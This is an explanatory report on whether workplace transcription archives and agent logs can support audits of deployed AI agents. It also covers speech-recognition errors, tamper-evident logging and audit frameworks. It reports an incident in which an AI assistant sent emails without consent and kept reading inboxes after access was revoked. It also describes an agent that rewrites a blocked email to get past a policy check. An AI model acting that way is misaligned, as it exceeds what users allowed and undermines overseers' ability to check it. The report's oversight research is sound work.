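# How comprehensive workplace transcription changes the oversight of deployed AI agents

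## Recorded workplaces, AI agents and the question of oversight

Comprehensive workplace transcription is the practice of recording and transcribing most work conversations by default and keeping the text searchable. The transcripts, together with the messages and documents indexed beside them, make up an organisation's archive. Some organisations have built such archives in the same years that they began giving work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending email, changing records or making payments. The archive can be read by agents and, with permission, by the people accountable for what the agents did. It is an open question whether this makes agents easier to check or mainly gives more power to whoever can search the text, and very little research addresses it directly. Most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as searching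 company documents for lawsuits.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary failure. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email gave away confidential details. Someone then has to work out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

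In an extension of the paper's example, the machine record shows that the agent ran under a sales assistant's account. The assistant says her manager asked for the email in Monday's meeting, but the manager remembers asking for a summary without customer names. If the company transcribed the meeting, one passage may show which of them is right. But the passage may be only half a sentence with two people talking over it, or the manager may have made the request in the corridor afterwards.

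AI agents sometimes send email that nobody asked for. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an August 2026 entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes a personal assistant that sent emails without its users' consent during private testing in San Francisco. It also kept reading inboxes after users had revoked its access. Such cases are hard to settle from transcripts because the task is to show that no one wanted the email sent. Finding no instruction supports that conclusion only if the archive is close to complete and the search is good.

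### What an audit needs

The machine record in the example is an agent log, which lists the agent's actions, with times, inputs, outputs and approvals where the system captures them. An audit uses this evidence to establish what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Oversight is broader than an audit because it includes people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and correct or stop it, including before the email goes out.

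Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal of the other two, means that someone can check afterwards whether the agent kept to the rules and, if it broke them, who should answer for it. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that check. The paper breaks this property down into five conditions. Auditing is the work of checking, done at a particular time with whatever evidence survives.

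Of these, transcription directly affects only auditability, which it can raise by adding evidence. Someone still has to carry out the audit, and a company with ten thousand hours of transcripts and nobody assigned to read them is no more accountable than it was before. It is also unclear whether speech is the evidence an auditor lacks. Nian and colleagues want records of tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Their list does not include workplace conversation, but people often give approvals aloud, so transcripts could capture some of them.

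### How far recording has spread

The available figures measure different things, and most of them come from parties with something to sell.

The most useful data on how often calls are recorded come from Roam, which makes virtual office software. Its users recorded an average of 22 per cent of their online calls in January 2026, up from 12 per cent a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *This meeting is being recorded. Did you know?* (2026), a column from the Financial Times. The data have the advantage of measuring actual use rather than questionnaire answers, but they cover only about 22,000 people, all of them customers for remote-work software. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom expects the rise to continue and to spread to phone calls and in-person meetings, but he advises Roam. Even these users, who commonly set recurring meetings to record automatically, left nearly four in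 five calls unrecorded.

In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed American adults, commissioned by a law firm, 33.4 per cent said that an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. An AI notetaker is an app or device that records, transcribes and summarises conversations. Another 22.4 per cent could not say whether anyone had recorded them. Of the 167 people who had been in meetings with a notetaker, about a third said that someone always asked permission first, and a quarter said that nobody ever did. Software Finder, a marketplace for business software, reported that 19 per cent of workers frequently use AI for meeting notes, and that hybrid workers do so at twice the rate of people who work in person. Comprehensive transcription covers most of a person's conversations, not just an occasional meeting, so the share of people who work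 under it is probably much smaller than any of these figures.

The habit goes further in the technology industry. *This Conversation Is Being Recorded. They All Are*, a beSpacific post that extracts a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026, describes phones on the table at meetings and people switching on a transcription app during impromptu chats with co-workers. *People Are Starting to Record Every Conversation They Have Without Disclosing It* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an example from the same report. Michelle Lim, who runs the marketing platform Flint, assumes that others are recording her and wishes every room had Granola, a popular notetaker that runs on the user's own computer without adding a visible bot to the call. These anecdotes come from people who were happy to tell a reporter about recording, and they are little evidence of what happens in workplaces outside the technology industry.

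Individual workers often start recording before management has a view on it. Sam Liang, head of the transcription company Otter.ai, said in UC Today's *The AI Colleague Who Never Forgets* (2025) that many large firms contact him after noticing that hundreds or even thousands of their staff already use his product. He wants to sell those firms a searchable record of who said what across departments and years. He expects recording to become the default soon, though he has a commercial interest in that outcome. Some small companies already record by default. SpecStory's *Recording by default*, the startup's account of its own set-up, recommends importing every Zoom recording automatically and giving the whole team access.

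Other organisations limit transcription. Confluence (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, reports that the firm keeps transcription off unless everyone in a conversation agrees that recording would improve it, and that its staff ask for notetaking tools brought by visitors to be removed. *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing such tools before meetings start. Transcription is growing despite this resistance, but comprehensive transcription still seems limited to a minority of firms, mostly in technology.

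### Haber's argument for recording everything

*Everything is Recorded Now* (Haber, 2026) makes the fullest case for comprehensive workplace transcription. David Haber writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and his June 10 essay calls this a great time to invest in the field. He also uses and praises Granola. His forecasts could still be right, but they also promote the field.

Haber argues that new employees can't learn their jobs from the customer database and company wiki alone. They also need to sit in meetings, where colleagues reveal what they expect of each other and how they handle odd cases that no document covers. He thinks an AI system learns a company the same way, except that it can attend every meeting. He therefore expects a model that has taken in two years of internal discussion to make a better assistant than one that has read only the documentation, and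 he believes agents will need this spoken context to do productive work.

He then claims that recording gives a company two advantages: individual staff get an assistant that understands the whole business, and executives get what he calls "top-down oversight". He reasons that AI may make the best employees ten times as productive but does nothing to keep them working toward the same goals, and that withdrawing a product costs far more than releasing it. He concludes that leaders need to know what their people are building, and that the obvious way is to send their own AI to the meetings they cannot attend and have it flag what matters.

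People at large companies ask Haber whether he has ever been sued, which he considers a fair question. He replies that professionals already write every email assuming a court may one day read it, and that recording extends the same caution to speech. He expects companies to exempt sensitive legal and personnel meetings, expects staff to game the exemptions, and thinks firms will add most of the controls afterwards. He also bet that the practice would be far less contested within six months. So far, events have gone against him. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) notes that plaintiffs filed a class action against Granola on July 30, following suits against Otter.ai and Fireflies.ai.

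Haber writes in the essay that OpenAI now records essentially everything, with agents standing in for senior leaders at meetings they miss. He gives no source for this, and no second account seems to have confirmed it. OpenAI does sell recording tools. According to its help page *ChatGPT Record*, ChatGPT can draw on transcripts of a user's past recordings when it answers later questions, and OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* explains that an employer's administrators set how long the transcripts are kept. But selling these tools doesn't prove that OpenAI records its own meetings. *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company dismissed a worker over an alleged listening device in its executive conference room. The dismissal doesn't settle the question either, since a company can record all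 its own meetings and still forbid anyone else to.

The more general claim, that agents benefit from access to what people say, has better support. The Information reported in 2025 that some AI researchers were recording their work so that future AI systems could learn to do their jobs. Chris Pedregal, Granola's chief executive, said in Platformer's *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss* that use of the connection that lets outside agents read its transcripts was growing faster than anything else the company tracks, though he gave no figures. Kleiner Perkins' *Granola* (2026) makes much the same case as Haber, but it comes from another venture capital firm, so it adds little independent support.

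This argument does not directly address the problem of the email, because Haber has in mind executives using an AI to watch employees and does not discuss how anyone would audit the agents. To cover that, he would need to add that if an agent acts on something it picked up from a meeting, whoever judges the action has to see what the agent picked up. That seems right, because for such an agent the transcript is an input like any typed instruction, and an auditor who ignores it will miss the cause of the action. But this holds only to the extent that agents act on speech, and it applies equally to the executive's own AI, since somebody would also have to check what it chooses to flag.

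### The case against

A sceptic could argue that recording everybody adds little to an audit, and that a company could get most of that gain by fixing its logs. If the company had required a named person to approve, in writing, any message that carries customer data outside, the investigator of the email could have read that approval without needing to hear Monday's meeting. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes this sort of accountability, with software that records each relevant event in a store that accepts additions but no deletions, and an interface for auditors. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds when they checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident entry. A transcript, by contrast, contains remarks that speakers never meant as formal permission, and it cannot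 guarantee that the agent received them.

Many companies, however, have not fixed their logs. Nian and colleagues find that existing records often omit approvals, retries and handoffs between agents, and a transcript could help an investigator fill these gaps. Even so, fixing the logs would be cheaper and less intrusive than keeping an archive of workplace transcripts.

The sceptic also worries about who benefits. *People are transcribing your conversations without asking. That puts you at risk*, a blog essay on the Wall Street Journal report, argues that people record for their own convenience, but the transcripts end up in a central store that authorities can subpoena and others can mine. Inside a company, the most obvious party to mine them is management. Pedregal told Platformer that chief executives ask him "all the time" for every employee's transcripts and notes, and that he refuses.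 His claim to refuse is good advertising for Granola, so it deserves some caution, but the demand he describes is what Haber's essay would lead one to expect. In the example, the manager may well have the right to search Monday's meeting while the assistant, who needs the passage to clear her name, does not. Such an archive would make the agent's action easier to explain, but it would also make it easier for management to control the explanation.

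People also adapt to being recorded. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, told the Associated Press that he says nothing of substance until the notetaker is off. The evidence on candour is mixed. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) mentions a study by a notetaker vendor in which junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings. But if Daniels is typical, a cautious colleague may put off or never make the remark an auditor would most like to find, such as a question on Monday about whether the customer names should really go out.

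Much of this disagreement is about facts, and the questions roughly follow the path of a spoken sentence. The first is whether the transcript accurately records what a manager said in Monday's meeting and identifies the speaker. The next is how much the agent log had already captured without the transcript. If the passage exists, the questions are whether a remark like "get it over to them" authorises an agent to send customer names, and whether an investigator can find it among thousands of hours of other talk. Agents complicate the search, since one of them may have read the passage before any human did, or written the summary that everyone now relies on. The people in the room may also have chosen their words for the recording or saved the real conversation for a walk outside. Finally, somebody decides who may search the archive, which raises the question of whether any rules can allow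 an audit of the agent without also letting in a manager who is merely curious about the assistant.

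## How speech becomes a searchable transcript, and what is lost

Before anyone can search Monday's meeting, software records the sound, transcribes it, identifies the speakers, usually writes a summary, and indexes the result. Each step relies mostly on the previous step's output, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end. Suppose the manager said "send them the summary without the customer names". The last four words can be lost at any of the five steps, and the rest would still read like a complete instruction.

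### Capture

A microphone picks up the sound in a room or on a call, and an app turns it into an audio file or a live stream. Capture fails if nobody starts the recording or someone pauses it, but it can also fail while the app is running. Some apps use a voice activity detector, a small model that identifies which stretches of audio contain speech, and discard everything else, including any speech the detector misses.

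*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) measured how many words can be lost when software removes silence before transcription. It tested Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, on sixteen whispered messages. When Whisper received all the audio, the transcripts lacked 1.8 per cent of the words. When a detector first removed what it classed as silence, they lacked 44.6 per cent. A different detector did almost no damage, so the result depended on the choice of detector, which few buyers of a notetaker would think to ask about. The messages were dictated by a single speaker, and people seldom whisper in meetings, but a quiet remark from the far end of a table could plausibly be lost in the same way.

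### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser converts audio into the most probable sequence of words. As Harrington, Wormald and Buckley explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), it combines the sounds in the recording with what it learned in training about which words tend to go together. This helps it recognise a predictable word that someone mumbles, but makes it more likely to get an unexpected word wrong.

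The standard measure of accuracy is word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a careful human one:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. The instruction "Do not let the agent pay invoices above five thousand" has ten words. If the recogniser drops "not", the error rate is only 10 per cent, but the instruction is reversed. If it produces "Do not let an agent pay any invoice above five thousand", it has made three errors and the rate is 30 per cent, but the meaning is preserved. Because the error rate gives every word the same weight, a low rate cannot guarantee that the important words are right.

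Error rates have fallen a great deal. Harrington and colleagues put the best systems of 2005 at 20 to 30 per cent, while the current leaders on a public ranking, the Open ASR Leaderboard, average about 4.4 per cent. For AMI, a long-used collection of recorded meetings, *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026) lists an older recogniser at 28.4 per cent and the recent Qwen3-ASR at 10.6 per cent.

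Transcription is much less accurate when one device records a whole room. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested commercial services on 129 short office meetings with three to seven speakers each. Word error rates were between 30 and 39 per cent on the original audio, and between 36 and 50 per cent with added background noise. The same Qwen3-ASR model that scores 10.6 per cent on AMI scored 33.1 per cent here. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because about 30 per cent of the speech in these meetings overlaps, and word error rate can penalise a transcript just for putting two simultaneous sentences in a different order.

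Two other tests found similar error rates. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that Google Meet averaged 31 per cent on fairly clear recordings without background noise. In *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) tested Whisper on automotive engineering meetings and found an error rate of 23 per cent for one person presenting in good audio, but 65 per cent for a presentation mixed with discussion. Whisper also transcribed "sintering", a way of making solid parts from powder, as "centering". Even with recent software, it is reasonable to expect an error in every third or fourth word of a lively discussion around one microphone.

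Transcription errors are also more common with some accents and with short utterances. Harrington and colleagues used existing recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard British accents, made in a quiet room with a microphone around each man's neck. Errors still made up about 10 per cent of the transcripts, and most of the substitutions changed the meaning. For example, "any sort of music or radio" became "any sort of music already". The study had no comparison group, but Harrington's earlier work found more errors for West Yorkshire speakers than for speakers of standard southern English. In *CARB* (Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues, 2026), 138 people from 54 countries read out scripted answers, and error rates were higher for heavy accents and short utterances. A one-word answer gives the recogniser almost no context, which is a problem for audits because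 people often approve something with a single word.

Transcription errors can also hurt the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* reports that subtitle errors lowered viewers' opinion of both the speaker and the content. Someone whose accent the software handles badly may therefore seem less competent to people who read the transcript than to people who heard them speak.

Some losses leave no visible sign. In the whispering test, two services cut off the last three or more words of four messages out of sixteen. An instruction could lose "without the customer names" this way. Google's Gemini and ElevenLabs also offer a setting that deliberately removes fillers, repeats and self-corrections. That suits someone dictating an email, but if the manager said "send it to the client, no, wait, to me first", an auditor needs to see the correction. Harrington and colleagues also noticed errors in punctuation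 and timestamps. A stray full stop can make "send it?" look like an order, and a wrong timestamp makes it harder to match a remark to the agent log.

### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes produce words that nobody said. The best-known figures, now dated, come from Koenecke and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that about 1 per cent of Whisper transcripts contained invented content and that about 38 per cent of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites that study and a 2025 one in which Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of clips without speech.

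More recent tests show that the problem depends heavily on the version and set-up. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), every OpenAI version of Whisper tested produced words on all 4,421 clips without speech, while an adapted version did so on 8.5 per cent. Mansoor and colleagues played ten silent or noisy clips to several set-ups. OpenAI's older hosted Whisper produced text on all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching", while its newer streaming service produced none, though ten clips is a very small sample. A company can also suppress invented text by discarding silence before recognition, but this risks losing quiet speech, as described above.

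Recognisers also invent text during real speech. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid people to mark the text that seven recognisers invented on recordings of company earnings calls. They deliberately picked difficult clips, so their rates of 21 to 44 per cent are a poor guide to ordinary calls. All seven recognisers invented "okay" and "yeah", and six invented "yes". If the assistant asks "shall I let the agent send it?" and nobody answers, an invented "yes" would look just like permission. Some of the affected clips had word error rates as low as 6.25 per cent, so a low error rate doesn't rule out invented text.

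Speech recognisers are more likely to invent text when the audio is poor. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found that two recent speech models rarely invented text for parliamentary speech but did so in up to 20 per cent of cases on noisier phone conversations. When the audio drops out, some recognisers repeat the same phrase. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out 30 per cent of the audio, and a small version of Whisper added more than 50,000 words, 86 per cent of them in repetition loops. A plausible guess is harder to spot than a phrase repeated hundreds of times, and Harrington and colleagues found many such guesses. They judged 69 stretches of the recordings unintelligible after repeated listening, but the recogniser had supplied text for 57 of them and skipped the other twelve without marking a gap.

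### Speaker attribution

The next step uses the audio and the words to name the speaker of each stretch of speech. Software first groups stretches that seem to come from the same voice under labels such as "speaker 1", then has to match each label to a person. Many notetakers do this matching with a voiceprint, which ABC News describes as a biometric profile similar to a fingerprint.

Speaker attribution error uses the same formula as word error rate, except that a word counts as correct only if it is attributed to the right speaker. A correctly transcribed word attributed to the wrong speaker usually counts as two errors, a missing word for one person and an extra word for another. Vispute and colleagues calculated the measure within each meeting, then again under a stricter rule that each person must keep the same identity across all 129 meetings.

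| Service | Word error rate | Attribution error within a meeting | Attribution error across meetings | Identities created for 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30.4% | 33.6% | 36.1% | 14–16 |
| AssemblyAI | 31.9% | 37.2% | 48.3% | 14 |
| Deepgram | 31.7% | 55.1% | 58.7% | 26 |
| OpenAI | 39.3% | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71 |

OpenAI's word error rate comes from its separate transcription service, and all four relied on another company's voiceprints to recognise people across meetings. AssemblyAI and Deepgram have almost the same word error rate but are 18 points apart when speaker errors are also counted, a difference that a buyer comparing only word error rates would miss. The last column matters most for an archive, because if the software has split the manager into several people, a search for everything the manager said about customer names will return only some of it. The researchers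 work for a company with a competing system, which had the lowest attribution error across meetings of any commercial product in the test, though ElevenLabs did better within single meetings.

Overlapping speech and short remarks cause many of the errors in speaker labels. The four services in the table assign each word or segment to one speaker, even when two people talk at once. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes short remarks being merged into someone else's longer turn. If the assistant interrupted the manager to ask "with the names?", the transcript might attribute the question to the manager.

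Better equipment reduces attribution errors. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research contests, reports attribution errors ranging from about 70 down to about 11 per cent on the same kind of office meeting. However, the contestants could use several microphones, and most combined several models in ways that the review calls impractical. Speakers should also be easier to identify on video calls than in meeting rooms when each person joins from a separate device, because the software can detect which connection the sound came from.

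### Summaries

A language model summarises the main points, decisions and tasks in the transcript. Busy colleagues may read only the summary. Harrington and colleagues note that reviewers of automatic summaries may also look only at the summary, and that Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes how much time its probation transcription tool saves but no accuracy figures.

Summaries of bad transcripts can look as good as summaries of accurate ones. In the contest review, one AI model summarised each team's transcripts and another scored the summaries. The scores were nearly the same for the best and worst transcripts. The reviewers also altered correct transcripts, and they report an appreciable drop in scores when they deleted half the words but not when they randomly shuffled the speaker labels. They see some reason for optimism, since language models evidently recover a lot of meaning from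 bad text. But a model has little chance of working out who said what from shuffled labels, so the test was probably lenient about misattributed speech, and an auditor needs to know who said what.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for specific errors in language models' answers to questions about transcripts, a task close to summarising. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a meeting assistant. Their software learned which kinds of question produced failures and generated more of them, using 20 existing transcripts. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2 per cent of the questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3 per cent. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. But archived meetings would have many more transcription errors, which could lead the assistant to make more mistakes.

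The kinds of failure are more worrying than the rates. Of 1,049 failures, 27 per cent were vague remarks turned into confident claims, 16 per cent were words credited to the wrong person, 13 per cent were tentative talk presented as a decision and 10 per cent were tasks that were invented or made more specific than in the discussion. With GPT-5.2-chat, invented tasks were more common than words credited to the wrong person. Any of these failures could make it look as if the manager had approved the email.

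Researchers have studied omissions less. None of the Microsoft study's eight categories covers a dropped objection or a lost condition, although its evaluator did score completeness. When the researchers turned that score off, they flagged 5.2 per cent of answers instead of 7.1 per cent, which suggests that a fair number of failures were omissions. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, does have a category for missed turns. The 2025 work on speaker correction found that when several people discuss the same topic, the summary can become so general that it loses the differences between the speakers. For example, "The team agreed to send the client a summary" would describe Monday's topic fairly but leave out the one condition in dispute.

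Privacy measures can remove evidence too. Baeuerle and colleagues told their summariser to leave out personal data such as names, and a manual check of more than 20 summaries found no personal data. This protects the staff's privacy, but nobody could use those summaries to find out who approved something.

### Indexing

Indexing software stores the transcripts and summaries, along with details such as the date, the participants and who has permission to look, so that people and agents can search them. Errors in the transcripts and summaries carry over into the index, so an engineer who searches for the exact word "sintering" will not find a discussion where it was transcribed as "centering". Mansoor and colleagues found that every recogniser did worse on names than on other words in English dictation, getting between 81 and 95 per cent of name words right. An auditor searching for a customer's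 name may therefore miss a passage even if the rest of it is transcribed perfectly.

What a search can find also depends on what the company indexes. In the engineering trial, the chatbot searched the summaries, so it could not retrieve a condition that the summariser had dropped. If the index instead holds transcripts cut into short passages, "get it over to them" may be in a different passage from the sentence that explains what "it" was.

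### What only the recording can settle

Even a transcript with every word right leaves out tone, pauses and gestures. "Great, just send them everything" could be an instruction or a sarcastic complaint, and a reader can't tell which without hearing the tone of voice. A pause before "fine" may signal reluctance. Silence after a question may mean that the others agreed or that they had stopped listening. The contest review points out that audio carries cues to surprise, emphasis and hesitation that transcripts lack. Audio doesn't capture a nod either, so a manager who approves something by nodding leaves no record unless a camera is on.

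When people disagree about the words, someone has to go back to the recording, preferably before reading the transcript. Harrington and colleagues cite forensic research in which seeing a transcript changed what listeners heard in unclear audio. An investigator who has already read "with the customer names" may hear those words in the recording. It would be safer to give the clip to someone who knows neither the transcript nor the dispute, though that person may still be unable to make out the words. The final checker for Barański and colleagues marked 14 per cent of their deliberately difficult examples as inaudible.

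Keeping the audio is more intrusive than keeping only the text. Baeuerle and colleagues asked engineers whether they would agree to recording for meeting minutes if the recording was deleted after processing, and most of the 41 who answered said yes. A company that promises to delete recordings will find it easier to get consent. But if it deleted Monday's audio as soon as the transcript was ready, it can no longer check whether the manager said "with" or "without".

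## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

Even if Monday's audio is gone, the investigator has the agent log. A detailed log can show which message the agent sent, to whom and from whose account. It can also show that somebody allowed the message, but only if the company decided before the agent ran to record such approvals.

### One email, step by step

Most agents today run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing. A language model plans the next step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model reads the outcome before planning again. The report calls this software the harness. The agent's actions pass through the harness, so it is a natural place to write a log. It can also hold an action until a person approves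 it.

If the assistant types "send the client Monday's summary", the log stores her words, her account and the time. It doesn't store the meeting, so it leaves out the manager's condition about customer names unless she typed that too.

The model then plans to look up the customer records, query the outside service, draft the email and send it. Some harnesses save this plan and any plans the model rejected, while others save only the actions that followed. A saved plan can help an investigator see where the names came in, but the model generated the plan too, and it may not describe what produced the action.

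A log of tool calls can look complete and still be nearly useless. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. They therefore measure both coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of necessary details recorded for those actions. A log that records every message only as "email sent" has full coverage but almost no fidelity, and it could not show whether the customer names were in the email.

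In one version of the paper's example, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, the investigator can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check.

The approval needs its own entry that includes the version of the email the approver saw. Otherwise an approval of one draft could pass for an approval of another. A missing entry may mean that nobody approved the email or that the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell these cases apart, and they treat the problem as unsolved.

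Finally, the agent may hand part of the job to another agent, which picks a third-party add-on to send the message. The log may then show the second agent's call but not the request that started it. Hand-overs between companies are harder to trace, because each company may hold only its own part of the log. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent deals with agents from other organisations, no single organisation can control the whole system.

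### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of a complete audit as:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Part | Question | Possible answer for the email |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | The agent sent this text to this address at 15:02 |
| c, the context | In what circumstances? | A check blocked the first draft, and a person approved the second |
| ν, compliance | Did the action follow the rule? | No, because the approver was not a manager |
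| r, responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | The assistant's request, passed through two agents to the email tool |
| σ, integrity | How well is the evidence protected? | A signature covers every entry |

Any of the five parts can be missing while the others are in place. A company might know exactly what its agent sent and which rule that broke, yet be unable to trace the request beyond the last agent in the chain. Some parts also depend on others, since nobody can check compliance without knowing the action and its context, and none of the answers is very reliable if someone could have edited the log. The researchers argue informally that these five parts are enough, but they offer no proof and accept that other kinds of agent, such as robots, may need more.

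### When nobody can decide whether the agent complied

A compliance audit has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log is insufficient to tell which. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥ and state in their Proposition 1 when it must occur.

Let π be a rule and F_π the set of fields, or pieces of recorded information, needed to check it. Let S_π be the steps that could supply those fields, such as the email itself and any approval before it. For a log L, let F̂(s; L) be the fields about step s that an auditor can recover from it. Then, provided there is at least one such step:

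if some field f in F_π is absent from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥.

An auditor can decide the case only if every field in F_π appears in at least one of the relevant steps. If a field is missing from all of those steps, combining them doesn't supply it, so the auditor can't decide.

Suppose a rule requires a named manager to approve any message carrying customer data outside the company. An auditor needs to know what kind of data the message held, where it went and who approved it. If the system never stores the approver's name, the auditor cannot confirm that the agent complied, even with ten million other entries. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", and it is close to a definition, but it is useful because companies choose which fields to record long before they know what a dispute will be about. Later analysis can't recover information that was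 never recorded and left no trace elsewhere.

The proposition depends on a strict reading of "needed". A rule might require a manager to approve a message and also forbid sending it to a competitor. If the log shows that the message went to a competitor, the agent broke the rule whoever approved it. The approver's name is needed to prove compliance, but not to prove this violation. A company applying the proposition should therefore work out which fields it needs to prove compliance and which it needs to prove a violation, instead of making one list per rule.

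A larger limitation is that the framework covers only rules a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Nian and colleagues say it can't yet handle a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. The rule in their own email example is very close to this one. Even with a perfect log, someone would have to read the email and judge whether it gave away too much. The company could add a cruder rule that software can check, such as requiring approval for every email that draws on the customer database, but this would also delay many harmless messages.

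Recording more fields also creates a privacy risk, because a log that keeps the full text of the email becomes a second copy of the confidential details. Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing redacted summaries or hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, and pointing to fuller logs under stricter access controls. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a saved email is the one the agent sent. But if nobody saved the email, the auditor can't tell from the hash whether it contained names, so protecting privacy this way can leave a rule undecidable.

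### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3. A Level 0 log has no protection, so anyone with access can change an entry without detection. A Level 1 log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder old entries.

Level 2 adds a chain of hashes. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

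If someone later changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and the links after it also fail. An auditor finds the change by recomputing the chain from the beginning, as the open-source software from Ojewale and colleagues does.

An administrator who can rewrite the whole file can defeat a hash chain by changing entry 40 and recomputing every hash after it. Someone could also cut off the last few entries, leaving a shorter chain that still looks valid. One remedy is to store the latest hash regularly with an outside service, and Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping as an option. Another is Level 3, where the system signs entries or batches with a secret key so that an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Signing helps only if the people who might want to alter the log don't control the key.

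The level matters most when the people in a dispute have unequal power. If the manager's own department can edit the log, the assistant has no reason to accept it as proof that she acted alone. But even a signature proves only that an entry has not changed since it was signed. It doesn't show that the entry was accurate or that the system recorded everything, and signing an old log today can't reveal edits made last week.

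### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools that they built themselves.

The researchers first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The researchers reason that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce a trustworthy log. That is plausible, but the scan did not check whether any of the six projects records approvals, retries or hand-overs.

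Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, so the total also needs some caution. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Automatic sorting marked 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because the scanner had flagged deliberate design choices. The results are a reason to worry about agent security, but they can't be used to estimate how many companies could audit their agents.

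The second set of results concerns delay and is more convincing. The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds comes from Aegis, a program that stands between the model and its tools and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Its records are at Level 3. In a run of 1,000 consecutive calls, 99 per cent were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Waiting for a person to review a held call would take much longer. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, though real attackers may try other attacks.

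Aegis's records identify the component that made a call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of requests behind it, so they establish responsibility only in part. In the email case, the company would have excellent evidence that the agent sent the message but much weaker evidence of where the instruction came from.

The last set of results covers what an auditor can do when the logs are gone. The researchers had agents write with a hidden statistical signal in their word choice, so that someone with the right key could later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution at the level of agents fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the other methods they tried. The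 signal could help an auditor identify which agent wrote the sentence with the customer names, but not who asked for that sentence. The method works only if the company installed the signal beforehand.

Nian and colleagues have not yet combined these pieces in a complete audit of one deployed system. They also examined only open-source projects, and large companies may keep better logs in private. They have shown that good logging adds little technical overhead, but the evidence that most companies lack it is still indirect.

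### What different proposals would record

Ojewale and colleagues designed their records to cover a model's history, from training to deployment and monitoring. Each event has an identifier, a time, an actor, a type, details and hashes. Human decisions have their own entries, which can be approvals, waivers of a normal control or formal statements that a requirement has been met. Each of these entries records who made the decision and why, what it covers, any limits and the supporting documents.

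*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check authority each time an agent uses a tool, because permission to use an account isn't permission for everything the account can do. The assistant's login may let the agent email anyone, but that doesn't mean she agreed to any particular email.

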